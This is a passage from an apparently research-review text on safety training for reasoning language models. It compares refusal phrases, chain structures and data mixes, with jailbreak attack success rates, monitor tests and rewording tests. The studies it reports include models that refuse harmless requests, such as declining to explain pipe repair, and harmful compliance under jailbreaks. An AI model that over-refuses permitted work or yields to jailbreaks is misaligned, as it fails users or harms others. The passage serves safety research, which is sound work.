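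Testing only one version of a request can miss unsafe answers that other versions draw. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned harmful requests into templates by replacing the harmful terms with blanks. These are templates for what the user writes, not fixed sentences in the model's reasoning. They translated the templates into dozens of languages, filled each one with up to five different sets of terms and gave the resulting requests to seven open models. On the 500 requests they had held back from training, the first filling drew an unsafe answer from Apertus-70B for 14.4% of the templates. The figure rose to 25.8% when they counted every template for which at least one filling drew an unsafe answer. For Llama-3.3-70B, it rose from 5.9% to 13.1%.

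Some increase is inevitable, because five attempts give a model more chances to fail than one. If Apertus-70B had failed independently on each filling 14.4% of the time, it would have failed at least once on about 54% of the templates. The actual figure is less than half that, so the failures cluster in certain templates. The clustering is only partial, though. On 20.0% of the templates, the model failed with some fillings and not with others, and these templates produced 60% of its unsafe answers. Testing one version of each request can therefore give a fair idea of the average failure rate but miss many of the requests on which a model can fail.

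Neuwinger and colleagues also paraphrased the text around the blanks, and the effect depended on the type of request. In the held-back set, where many requests are long and written to manipulate the model, paraphrasing raised Apertus-70B's rate of unsafe answers from 11.7% to 15.4%. In a second set, made up of short, direct requests, it lowered the rate from 15.0% to 11.8%. The researchers suggest that a paraphrase mostly restates a short request but can change the framing of a long one. If stock sentences behave similarly, a close paraphrase of a single short sentence is an easy test to pass, and looser rewordings would reveal more.

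Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, changed individual words instead. They had models monitor records of AI agents at work, one step at a time, and decide when to interrupt. Each of the 1,139 records leads to harm, and the right moment to interrupt lies between the first sign of danger and the step that makes the harm irreversible. Many models interrupted too early. Sun and colleagues suspected lexical overfitting, meaning that the models were reacting to alarming words. To test this, they replaced words such as "knife", "steam" and "transfer" with neutral ones in all the records, without changing the events, and ran the monitors again.

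They then counted the cases in which a monitor that had interrupted too early now did so at the right time. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro made 115 such corrections and the open model QwQ-32B made 27, although both had interrupted too early in over 60% of the original records. Sun and colleagues conclude that the open models they tested depend more on alarming words. The count alone can't settle this, because it doesn't show what QwQ-32B did in the cases it failed to correct. It may have stopped interrupting once the words were gone, which would fit their account, or it may have continued to interrupt too early, in which case the words were not the cause. Distinguishing the two requires a record of how the monitor responded after rewording in every case where it had first interrupted too early. A run-time test of refusal likewise needs a record of which requests changed from refusal to compliance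 and which changed from compliance to refusal.

Both studies change the input, not the model's reasoning. They show that safety behaviour can depend on wording and that testing only one wording can miss this, but they can't show whether a model would still refuse if someone reworded its safety assessment.

### No significant difference is not equality

Even when a researcher has tested enough wordings, finding no statistically significant difference between them doesn't show that they are equally safe, because a test with too few prompts can miss a large difference. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

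That threshold is the equivalence margin, m. The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests, starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least m in one direction or the other, and the data have to overturn it. In practice, the researcher computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −m and +m. One can also turn the procedure round, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, and report the smallest margin that the data support:

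m_min = |d| + 1.645 × SE,

where d is the observed difference and SE its standard error.

For AltTrain's harmfulness rates, the estimates in the previous section give a smallest equivalence margin of about 4.8 points on the 7B model and 2.3 on the 8B model. Both are small compared with the gains in safety, so on this measure the two wordings are equivalent for most practical purposes, at least for the models tested. Equivalence is less clear for over-refusal. On the 8B model, the 90% interval for the change runs from a drop of 8.4 points to a rise of 1.2, so the data are compatible with no change but also with a fall from 14% to under 6%. On the 7B model, the smallest margin is 17.6 points.

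A difference can also be significant and still too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models showed significant gaps between the languages, but none exceeded 4.8 points, well within the declared margin of 10. The conclusion can also depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models with different internal designs and found five pairs equivalent at a strict margin and all ten at a slightly looser one, so it is important to choose the margin, m, before seeing the results. For refusal, a natural choice is the largest loss of safety that a developer would accept in exchange for freedom over the wording.

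Singh gives a formula for the number of test items needed when both models answer the same ones:

n = (2.49 × √p_d / m)²,

where p_d is the share of items on which the two models disagree. This gives an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if the true difference is zero. If two models disagree about 20% of harmless prompts, showing that their over-refusal rates are within 5 points takes about 495 prompts, nearly twice the 250 in XSTest. A margin of 2 points takes about 3,100. The share p_d can be above zero even when two models have identical totals, as it was in 128 of the 145 such comparisons that Singh found.

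Using more prompts does not reduce the noise from retraining. Random choices of this kind can even reverse a ranking. When Singh compared two compression methods, changing only the random sample of text used to set them up reversed their ranking in 5 of 8 comparisons.

If a rate has a standard deviation of σ across models trained on the same data, and a researcher trains k models on each of two wordings, training noise gives the difference between the two average rates a standard deviation of σ√(2/k). If σ is 4 points, this is 5.7 points with one run per wording and 2.5 points with five. Estimating σ also requires several runs.

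## Removing steps from the reasoning chain

A model may pass a rewording test because it never needed the reworded sentence. Researchers can check this with an ablation, in which they delete a component from the training examples, train a new model and measure how much worse it performs. In and colleagues did this for each of AltTrain's three steps and concluded that all three are essential. But most of the safety gain remained after each deletion, and removing the stock sentence did not make either model less safe.

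### AltTrain without each step

The training example about the blog post shows what each deletion does. Without problem understanding, the chain opens directly with the verdict that the instruction is "extremely harmful" and the reason. Without the harmfulness assessment, it restates the request and then declares that no further consideration is necessary, with no verdict in between. Without conditional reasoning, it ends as soon as the reason is complete, and the stock sentence never appears. In and colleagues trained R1-7B and R1-8B on each format, with these results in percent:

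| Training format | Harmfulness, 7B | Harmfulness, 8B | Over-refusal, 7B | Over-refusal, 8B | Reasoning, 7B | Reasoning, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 82.2 | 83.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 72.6 | 58.1 |
| All three steps | 14.3 | 4.8 | 31.6 | 14.0 | 69.5 | 59.8 |
| No problem understanding | 1.7 | 1.6 | 20.4 | 14.0 | 70.5 | 56.3 |
| No harmfulness assessment | 31.5 | 15.6 | 18.8 | 19.8 | 71.5 | 59.4 |
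| No conditional reasoning | 8.5 | 4.1 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 64.7 | 59.3 |

The assessment is the only step whose removal made the models less safe. The harmfulness rate rose by 17.2 points on the 7B model and 10.8 on the 8B model, far more than the choice of prompts would explain. But even without the assessment, the method lowered the rate by 50.7 points on the 7B model, 75% of the full method's 67.9-point reduction. On the 8B model, it lowered the rate by 67.9 points, 86% of the full method's 78.7-point reduction.

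A model trained without the assessment never writes that a request is harmful, but it still has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to know when to write the stock sentence. It does this fairly well, refusing fewer than 20% of harmless requests, so most of the sorting doesn't require a written assessment. If the model had learned only the ordered steps, removing the assessment should have reduced its safety more than it did. A mixed explanation fits the results better, in which most of the effect comes from the recurring ending and the written assessment adds some accuracy.

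Without the stock sentence, harmfulness was 8.5% on the 7B model and 4.1% on the 8B model, slightly lower than with it. This weakens the rewording test considerably, because rewording a sentence that In and colleagues could delete without losing safety was unlikely to do much damage. A harder test would reword the sentence in the version without the assessment, where it is the only distinctive text left in a harmful chain.

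The deletion does not prove that the original models ignored the sentence, because each version is a newly trained model that can come to rely on whatever the researchers left in. In the full format, the verdict "harmful" and the stock sentence always occur together, so training could attach refusal to either, and a model trained without one could rely on the other. In every version, the harmful chains also end after a sentence or two. In and colleagues did not remove the assessment and the stock sentence together, which would have shown whether stopping early is enough by itself to produce refusal.

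### Whether every step is essential

In and colleagues write that "each step of our reasoning structure is essential" for safe reasoning that preserves the model's other abilities. They credit the assessment step with safety, and the problem understanding and conditional reasoning steps with protecting performance on mathematics and code. They write that removing either of the latter two "degrades reasoning performance", but each removal clearly did so on only one model. Without problem understanding, the reasoning score fell by 3.5 points on the 8B model and rose by 1.0 on the 7B model. Without conditional reasoning, it fell by 4.8 points on the 7B model and by only 0.5 on the 8B model.

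Even the larger drops, of 3.5 and 4.8 points, are suggestive at best. Calculated from the published scores and test sizes, the standard error of each reasoning average is about 2.4 points, mostly because AIME 2024 has so few problems. The difference between two models then has a standard error of about 3.3 points, or somewhat less if both tend to solve the same problems.

The 7B model did better on all three measures without the problem understanding step than with the full method. It complied with 1.7% of harmful requests instead of 14.3%, refused fewer harmless ones and scored slightly higher on reasoning, which suggests the step is not essential. On the 8B model, removing the step also reduced harmfulness but may have weakened reasoning.

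One possible reason for the gain in safety is that the problem-understanding sentence often adopts the user's goal as the model's own, as in "Okay, so I need to write a blog post". Yamaguchi and colleagues' identity-theft example showed that such an opening can strongly favour compliance. A chain that begins with the verdict avoids this opening. In and colleagues did not test this explanation. The gain is large, at 12.6 points on the 7B model, compared with 1.8 for rewording the stock sentence.

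### Refusing without an assessment

Direct refusal goes further than any of these ablations, because its one-sentence chain gives a decision but no reason. In and colleagues trained five sizes of distilled R1 model on the direct-refusal data from *Safety Tax* and compared them with AltTrain (figures in percent):

| Model | Harmfulness, direct refusal | Harmfulness, AltTrain | Over-refusal, direct refusal | Over-refusal, AltTrain | Reasoning, direct refusal | Reasoning, AltTrain |
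|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7.5 | 4.5 | 72.4 | 69.6 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| 7B | 6.8 | 14.3 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 55.8 | 69.5 |
| 8B | 10.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 | 14.0 | 54.1 | 59.8 |
| 14B | 11.5 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 20.8 | 71.9 | 74.6 |
| 32B | 6.7 | 3.7 | 15.6 | 11.2 | 75.7 | 78.0 |

AltTrain was safer on average at four of the five sizes, but direct refusal did better than one might expect from a method with no assessment. On the WildJailbreak prompts, direct refusal had a lower harmfulness rate than AltTrain at every size, for example 14.4% against 36.8% on the 7B model. AltTrain should have had the advantage there, because its training requests come from the SafeChain data, which Jiang and colleagues drew from WildJailbreak. Over-refusal was higher with direct refusal on the 1.5B, 8B and 32B models and lower on the other two. AltTrain had higher reasoning scores at every size.

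The comparison isn't quite fair, because AltTrain's data include 100 harmless examples and the direct-refusal data have none. The earlier *R1-ACT* paper reports results for the three-step structure without harmless examples. Harmfulness on the 7B model was 4.1% with the structure and 3.3% with direct refusal. The model with the structure failed to comply with 77.6% of harmless requests, against 45.2% for direct refusal, but scored 69.8 on reasoning against 55.8. In the 2026 paper, which uses more prompt sets and a different judge, the structure led to less harmfulness than direct refusal (2.3% against 6.8%) but still more over-refusal. So the structure clearly protected the 7B model's reasoning scores, while its effect on safety depended on how the researchers measured it.

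Training on direct refusals can also make a model refuse many harmless prompts. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the small model Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of harmless XSTest prompts after such training. A low harmfulness rate after this training may therefore be partly due to excessive refusal.

### Assessing without refusing

Prompting a model to assess harm produces the opposite failure, in which the model makes the assessment and then helps anyway, as in the transcript about the sexist email. *R1-ACT*, by In and colleagues, preceded each request with a sentence asking the model to determine whether the request was harmful or benign before responding. Average harmfulness on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak fell from 80.2% to 54.6% for R1-7B and from 82.7% to 51.0% for R1-8B. The sentence did not tell the model what to do if the request was harmful. In 2026, the same researchers added an instruction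 not to comply in that case, but many responses were still harmful.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, found the same gap in a model they had trained to reason about safety. In their method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, GPT-4o writes example chains that follow a set of guidelines, and a Llama base model learns to reproduce the chains without seeing the guidelines. One guideline requires the model to reflect on its reasoning and score its safety from 0 (seriously harmful) to 1. In a published transcript, a jailbreak prompt asked for help planning a violent protest. The model criticised its own draft, scored it 0.0 and then put the harmful content in its answer.

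To close this gap, the researchers added a guideline that the model should return to its scores and adjust its answer to match them. The resulting chains end with the model stating the lowest score it gave and that it will refuse. On 200 jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 31.5% for a model trained on refusals alone, 30.0% for one trained to reason without reflecting, 11.0% with reflection and scores, and 4.5% with the added guideline. The scores evidently helped even before the researchers tied the answer to them, and the guideline then reduced successful attacks from 22 to 9.

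This result supports the idea that a judgement has to be connected to an action, but the connection may not be logical. The added passage contains the refusal just before the answer, so it could also work as a recurring cue. Wang, Qin and colleagues did not add a passage of similar length without the score, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. They also do not report how often the model ignored a low score.

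AltTrain's models did not need such a link when In and colleagues removed the stock sentence, probably because every training chain for a harmful request still ended right after the verdict, so the models could learn to stop from position alone. A model that is only prompted has not been trained to stop there, and it continues towards a solution as usual.

### The number of harmless examples

The same three steps can produce a safe model or an unsafe one, depending on the mix of training examples. In and colleagues varied the number of harmless examples and kept the format fixed (figures in percent):

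| Harmless examples | Harmfulness, 7B | Harmfulness, 8B | Over-refusal, 7B | Over-refusal, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 78.0 | 52.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 51.6 | 25.2 |
| 100 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The 7B model's harmfulness rose by 71.1 points as the number of harmless examples increased from 0 to 500, about 40 times the change from rewording. With 500, the models were nearly as compliant as before training, although every example followed the three steps. Reasoning scores hardly changed, staying between 68.0 and 70.7 on the 7B model. Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. When they left 100 harmless examples out of their data, attack success on a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 4.0–7.3% to 1.3–2.0%, and over-refusal rose to as much as 54.7%.

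The mix of harmful and harmless training examples could have its effect by changing how the model assesses requests. With no harmless examples, "I think this instruction is" is always followed by a verdict of harmful, so a model can reduce its training loss by writing that verdict for every request. With 500 harmless examples, the verdict is "not harmful" in a third to a half of the examples, depending on whether the harmless ones were added to the harmful ones or replaced some of them. The labelling test would not detect a general shift toward one verdict, because its score depends only on how the requests rank.

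Length may also matter, because a harmless AltTrain example is many times longer than a harmful one. The harmful examples supply about 36% of the reasoning text when there are 100 harmless examples, but at most 10% when there are 500. If training gives each token equal weight, the model in the 500-example case is trained mostly to work through a request and very little to stop.

This also complicates the ablation that removed conditional reasoning. That step is only the stock sentence in a harmful example but nearly the whole chain in a harmless one. If In and colleagues deleted it from both, as their description implies, they also removed most of the reasoning text in the harmless examples. Such a shift towards harmful examples would be expected to raise over-refusal, which was higher in the 7B model (45.2% against 31.6%). It could also explain that model's lower harmfulness, so the result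 can't isolate the effect of the stock sentence. Isolating it would require deleting the sentence from the harmful examples and leaving the harmless ones unchanged.

More data can improve both rates at once, as it did for the 7B model trained on 3,000 examples. The proportions of the data still matter for any claim about structure, because a developer who copied AltTrain's three steps with different proportions could get a model that refuses almost nothing.

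### Long, short, template and empty chains

Zhang and colleagues made a broader comparison in a study released in May 2025 and published at the ACL conference in 2026. They combined each of 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak prompts and collected several kinds of response. For each kind, they trained on 1,000 responses that the safety classifier ReasoningShield had accepted, plus 100 harmless XSTest prompts with answers from R1.

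The long chains came from R1, with instructions to assess the risk first, refuse at once if the request broke the rules, and ignore fictional framing. GPT-4o wrote the short chains and the template chains, which go through eight categories of harm. The long chains average 397 tokens with their answers, the short ones 155 and the template ones 176. The empty version has no reasoning, only the stock apology. Zhang and colleagues report the following average attack success rates, in percent:

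| Model | Before training | Long | Short | Template | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 63.3 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 63.3 |
| R1-8B | 60.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0 | 6.7 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| R1-32B | 52.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 26.7 |

Across the four models, the rate averaged 5.7% for long chains, 6.8% for short ones and 4.2% for templates. Empty chains had no effect on R1-7B and cut the rate by only about half on R1-8B and R1-32B. On Qwen3-14B, they gave the lowest rate of all, but the model's score on a coding test fell from 63.9 to 25.9.

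The researchers tested only 50 harmful questions, each used plain and under two attacks. A single response therefore changes the score on each attack by two points and the average by 0.7 points. On R1-7B, templates and long chains differ by four responses out of 150. These results are enough to show that templates and long chains both work and that empty chains mostly don't, but not to rank templates above long chains. The over-refusal rates, all below 15%, also need some caution, because the 150 harmless test prompts come from the same XSTest collection as the harmless training examples.

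Zhang and colleagues attribute the similar results to a shared structure. In all three formats, the model analyses the problem, checks it against a policy and formulates a response. The long chains mainly add speculation about the user's motives, such as whether the user is just curious, which seldom changes the verdict. The results are decent evidence for this explanation, since the formats differ much more in wording than AltTrain's two stock sentences do. However, this is still a retraining test, with a new model trained for each format, and each format has its own regularities. For instance, the instructions for the long chains require every refusal to begin with "Sorry".

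The content of the chain mattered in another experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that R1's ordinary safe responses often contained what they call weak vacillation, in which the model rejects the harmful core of a request but considers playing along with its framing. For example, it might decline to explain how to make a bomb but offer to write the scene as a detective story. The safety classifier did not flag such responses as unsafe, and their share rose from 33% to 66% after filtering.

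The researchers then trained R1-7B on three sets of 250 responses. The attack success rate was 45.0% with the ordinary filtered set. It did not fall when they excluded every risky pattern except weak vacillation, but it fell to 21.0% when they excluded weak vacillation too. Training on chains that reach the right verdict can therefore still make the model too accommodating. Some of the difference may come from the requests, because excluding responses with weak vacillation also removes the jailbreak prompts that had pushed R1 toward complying.

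### Why an empty chain fails where one sentence succeeds

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the empty chains that safe decisions need at least a little reasoning. Yet In and colleagues made R1-7B and R1-8B, two of the same models, much safer by training them on a single unexplained sentence. *Safety Tax* reports an even larger effect on another reasoning model, s1.1-32B, whose rate fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, though its average reasoning score also fell from 63.4 to 32.5. The studies of R1-7B and R1-8B differ in several ways:

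| | Empty chain (Zhang and colleagues) | Direct refusal (In and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the chain | None | "I should not answer this question!" |
| Final answer | The same apology every time | A refusal written for the request |
| Harmful training requests | 200 questions in 20 jailbreak prompts | 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails collection |
| Harmless training examples | 100, with long reasoning | None |
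| Test prompts | 50 questions, plain and under two attacks | 924 prompts in six sets |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 | A vote among three models |
| Longest response | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

The evaluations can't explain much of the discrepancy. Each group used the same procedure to measure its models before and after training, and on R1-7B one group found no change while the other found a drop of 75 points. The training data is a more likely explanation.

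The sentence itself might matter. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls it a "uniform meta-cognitive anchor" and gives an example in which a user asks for the home address of the actor Bill Murray. The sentence is unchanged, but the answer explains that the information is private. The model therefore gets some practice in saying what is wrong with a request, though after the decision, while the empty-chain data give it none.

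Training on empty chains also leaves the model's old way of reasoning unchanged. Zhang and colleagues observed that a model trained this way leaves the chain empty and refuses when it recognises the harm, but may start to reason and then comply when it doesn't. The refusal examples contain no reasoning, so the model doesn't learn from them how to switch to a refusal once it has started reasoning.

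The harmless examples may be the most important difference. An empty-chain refusal is 17 tokens long, while Zhang and colleagues' harmless examples average about 1,430. By token count, the 1,000 refusals make up only 11% of the training text, compared with 52% for short chains, 55% for templates, 74% for long chains and 100% in the direct-refusal data. AltTrain lost nearly all its safety when harmful examples made up a similarly small share, so an empty chain might fail because the harmless examples outweigh the refusals, not because the model needs to reason.

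Qwen3-14B is an exception, since it became very safe on the same unbalanced data. But before training, it already refused 96% of the plain harmful requests, whereas R1-7B refused only 40%. Alibaba also built the Qwen3 models to answer with or without reasoning, and the mode without reasoning uses an empty chain. The new training may only have had to make Qwen3-14B use a mode it already had for harmful requests.

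A simple test would be to train R1-7B on the empty chains without any harmless examples. If attack success stayed near 63%, the missing text would be the more likely cause. If it fell to the level of direct refusal, the mix of data would have caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment on the long, short and template chains but not on the empty ones.

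## Replacing the safety phrase with one of a different meaning

The paraphrase by In and colleagues kept the meaning of AltTrain's stock sentence, so their test can't show whether the meaning matters. A more direct test puts a fixed phrase with a different meaning in the same place. The model's behaviour should change if it refuses because of the meaning, but not if any recurring phrase would have the same effect.

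### Training only the first sentence

SafePath suits this kind of test because it trains only the opening phrase of the chain. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned distilled R1 models to begin their reasoning about harmful requests with "Let's think about safety first". The training example for a harmful request ends there, with no verdict, refusal or closing marker, so the loss covers only the phrase's eight tokens. The model writes the rest of the chain as it normally would.

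The 8B model was trained on 40 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and 40 mathematics problems with R1's solutions, in 20 steps of four examples. The phrase therefore appeared about 40 times during training, compared with about 13,500 times for AltTrain's stock sentence. The 7B model was trained on 400 harmful prompts and no mathematics. Both runs took less than five minutes.

On 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, the 8B model's harmfulness fell from 36.2% to 7.7% and the 7B model's from 41.4% to 12.7%. The 8B model's compliance fell from 82.7% to 5.7% on hand-written jailbreaks and from 95.0% to 26.3% under the PAIR attack. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, the 7B model's score barely changed, but the 8B model's fell from 90.4% to 84.0%. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) varied the share of training examples with a fixed opening from 0 to 100% and also reports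 safety gains at every model size.

Jeung and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *First Token Matters* that SafePath raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5.2% to 74.8% for R1-8B and from 13.2% to 54.8% for R1-7B, but only from 1.6% to 9.2% for the newer Qwen3-8B. Some of the safety gain on the R1 models therefore probably comes from refusing most prompts that look alarming, whether or not they are harmful.

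SafePath's training data contain no refusals, so the model can learn when to write the phrase but not that a refusal should follow. What it writes after the phrase must depend largely on how it already tended to continue such a sentence. Of the four hypotheses about what a model learns, this favours the one in which the model responds to the phrase's meaning over the one in which it memorises a link between the phrase and refusal.

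The trained model also writes the phrase in places where it wasn't trained to. Jeung and colleagues found that the 8B model wrote it an average of 0.22 times per response on MATH500 problems, 1.71 times on StrongREJECT requests and more than 8 times under the PAIR attack. In one transcript, a user asks for an essay justifying racial discrimination, and the model repeats the phrase several times as it reasons. Jeung and colleagues interpret the repetition as the model correcting its course under pressure.

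The model seems to have linked the phrase to harmful content and not just to the start of the chain. But the counts are per response, so they may partly reflect longer responses, which leave more room for repetition. Language models also tend to repeat sentences they have already written.

### Calling the request harmful, or refusing it

Jeung and colleagues trained two more versions of the 8B model with the same settings but different openings. One version opens by calling the request harmful, and the other opens by refusing. The table gives the results in percent. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

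| Trained opening | BeaverTails harmfulness | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 90.4 | 44.4 | 53.3 |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 7.7 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| "I think it's a harmful request" | 2.7 | 47.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 |
| "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" | 2.0 | 75.8 | 42.9 | 36.7 |

Every opening reduced harmfulness by nearly 80% or more, so the gain in safety doesn't depend on one exact phrase. The two blunter openings reduced it further than SafePath's own phrase did, by more than chance would explain. They may also have made the model refuse more in general, but Jeung and colleagues did not test this.

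The side effects, however, depended heavily on the wording. In a published example, all three models begin their response to a harmless currency conversion problem with the safety phrase they learned. The SafePath model then works out the answer. The model trained to call requests harmful replies "I shouldn't help with this", and the one trained to refuse responds that it must avoid giving financial advice. This is decent evidence that the meaning of the phrase matters, because if the phrases worked only as arbitrary signals, there would be no obvious reason for the responses to differ so much.

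Meaning alone doesn't explain the size of the losses, though. An outright refusal should lower math scores more than "I think it's a harmful request", but it lowered the MATH500 score by 14.6 points and the milder opening lowered it by 42.8. The models may have differed in how often they wrote their openings on harmless problems. SafePath wrote its phrase an average of 0.22 times per MATH500 problem, so at most 22% of its responses contained it. If the model trained to call requests harmful had written its opening on 22% of the problems and failed all of those, it would have scored about 70.5%. It scored 47.6%, so it must have written the opening more often or lost accuracy in some other way. Jeung and colleagues don't report how often this model wrote its opening.

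The opening "I think it's a harmful request" closely resembles AltTrain's "I think this instruction is harmful because", yet AltTrain slightly improved the 8B model's reasoning score. This is probably because AltTrain's harmless examples include the same opening words followed by "not harmful". The mathematics problems in Jeung and colleagues' data contain no assessment, so their model was trained on only the "harmful" verdict.

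### A polite phrase that increases refusals

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested a phrase unrelated to safety in models that answer without a reasoning chain. In many safety datasets, the response to a harmful request consists of a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale explaining the danger. Kim and Kim mixed 256 such examples with 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers. They fine-tuned four base models on several versions of this data that differed only in the safety responses.

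The main finding is that the stock refusal causes many of the false refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 61% of harmless XSTest prompts when its training responses had both a rationale and a stock refusal, 52% with only the refusal and 29% with only the rationale. Each version complied with no more than 6% of harmful requests. A one-sentence rationale, about as long as a stock refusal, worked as well on this model as a full one, so length doesn't explain the difference. Rationales that named the requested action lowered false refusals further, to 20%.

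Kim and Kim then replaced the stock refusal with "Thank you for asking!" and left the rationale as it was. They also tried 15 differently worded refusals in place of the stock ones. False refusals on XSTest were as follows, in percent:

| Safety responses in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale only | 29 | 25 | 32 | 35 |
| "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | 56 | 45 | 49 | 46 |
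| Stock refusal and rationale | 61 | 51 | 56 | 63 |
| One of 15 refusals and rationale | 45 | 37 | 56 | 57 |

The polite phrase raised false refusals on all four models, by 11 to 27 points. On every model except Qwen, it had at least 70% of the effect of a stock refusal. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the Llama model trained on rationales alone explained how to use epoxy putty. The one trained with the polite phrase thanked the user, warned that working with pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber.

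This result supports the hypothesis that any consistent marker will work, since nothing in "Thank you for asking!" suggests a refusal. The model seems to have learned that a warning follows the phrase. That explanation holds only if the phrase was absent from the ordinary answers. Kim and Kim write that they added it to all responses in "the Rationale-Only dataset", which probably means the 256 safety responses. If the 1,024 ordinary answers had also included it, four fifths of the examples would have linked it to being helpful.

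The experiment is much less informative about safety itself, because models trained on rationales alone already refused nearly all harmful requests, and the rationale still followed the polite phrase. The models in this experiment would probably have stayed safe whatever phrase came first.

A fixed opening may also make the model commit to a refusal too soon. A stock opening can follow from a single alarming word, whereas a rationale starts with words about the particular request. Kim and Kim measured the entropy of the first token, which is zero when one token has all the probability. On harmful prompts, Llama's average was 1.11 after training on rationales alone and 0.04 after training with stock refusals. They also removed words from harmless prompts one at a time to see which most influenced the first token. With stock refusals, the most influential words were risky-sounding or uninformative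 in about 90% of the prompts they inspected, compared with less than 3% with rationales alone.

In a related test, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to training responses about requests containing a chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot". They tested five words on each of the four models. In all 20 cases, the model's rate of answering harmless questions containing the word was 6 to 28 points lower than that of a model trained on rationales alone. The effect sometimes spread to other words. Llama's rate of answering harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusals were attached to "drug" or "kill".

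Training with 15 different refusals is close to training with a closing sentence that varies from example to example. On Llama, compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on both test sets. On Mistral, it rose from 1% to 10% on one and from 0% to 9% on the other. Gemma and Qwen had smaller increases, to 6% or less. Models therefore don't need a single repeated sentence to refuse, although using one made some of them safer. They could still have memorised the 15 refusals, because each appeared in about 17 examples, roughly as many as some models needed to learn Li and colleagues' backdoor tag.

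### Openings added without training

Researchers can also insert a safety phrase into the reasoning chain of a model that was not trained on that phrase. The model cannot have memorised a link between the phrase and refusal, so any effect must come from associations it already had, including the meaning of the words.

Jeung and colleagues added SafePath's phrase to the start of untrained models' reasoning chains. On BeaverTails, harmfulness fell from 36.2% to 20.7% for the 8B model and from 41.4% to 22.1% for the 7B model. Training lowered it further, to 7.7% and 12.7%. Since the phrase already opened every chain in the untrained models, training must have changed what the models did after it. Yang and colleagues' over-refusal figures support this. On R1-8B, over-refusal was 22.4% with the phrase added to an untrained model and 74.8% after SafePath training. The meaning of the phrase therefore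 explains only part of SafePath's effect.

Yang and colleagues compared eight wordings of the phrase on untrained models. They wrote each one at the start of the chain and measured harmfulness on StrongREJECT, in percent:

| Opening | R1-7B | R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.2 | 37.4 |
| "Safety" | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| "Safety first" | 22.7 | 3.8 |
| "Safety first." | 25.9 | 3.5 |
| "Think safety first." | 27.8 | 8.3 |
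| "Please think safety first." | 15.7 | 7.4 |
| "Let's think safety first." | 25.9 | 9.9 |
| "Let's think about safety." | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 24.6 | 10.5 |

Every wording reduced harmfulness considerably, and the single word "Safety" did at least as well as the full sentence, which is evidence against SafePath's exact phrase having a special effect. The wording still had some influence. Adding "Please" to "Think safety first." barely changes the meaning, but it lowered the 7B model's harmfulness rate by 12.1 points. That is about 3.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance even though it is the largest gap in that column. The same edit made almost no difference on the 8B model. Differences between studies can be nearly as large. For SafePath's full phrase on the 7B model, Jeung and colleagues report 14.8%, about 10 points lower than Yang and colleagues.

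All eight openings contain the word "safety", so the comparison can't show whether an unrelated phrase would also work. Yang and colleagues found that these models begin the vast majority of responses to harmful requests with words like "Okay" or "Alright". An opening such as "Weather first" would also replace the "Okay", and might reduce harm for that reason alone. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Jeung and colleagues tested such an opening.

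Jeung and colleagues compared SafePath's phrase with two simpler methods. ZeroThink closes the reasoning immediately, leaving the chain empty. LessThink closes it after one sentence, in which the model states that the user asked for this and it can answer "without thinking much". Both reduced average harmfulness more than SafePath's phrase did on all five sizes of untrained model. For the 8B model, average harmfulness over StrongREJECT and BeaverTails was 4.1% with ZeroThink, 10.2% with LessThink and 15.3% with SafePath's phrase. LessThink's sentence doesn't mention safety and even commits the model to answering, so its benefit probably comes from cutting the reasoning short.

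LessThink's sentence itself seems to make responses more harmful. ZeroThink and LessThink both end the chain almost at once, but at every model size, harmfulness was higher with the sentence than with ZeroThink's empty chain. The difference was largest on the 1.5B model, whose StrongREJECT rate was 2.3% with an empty chain and 36.5% with the sentence. Adding a promise to answer made these models more compliant, as one would expect if its meaning affected them.

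### Phrases added later in the response

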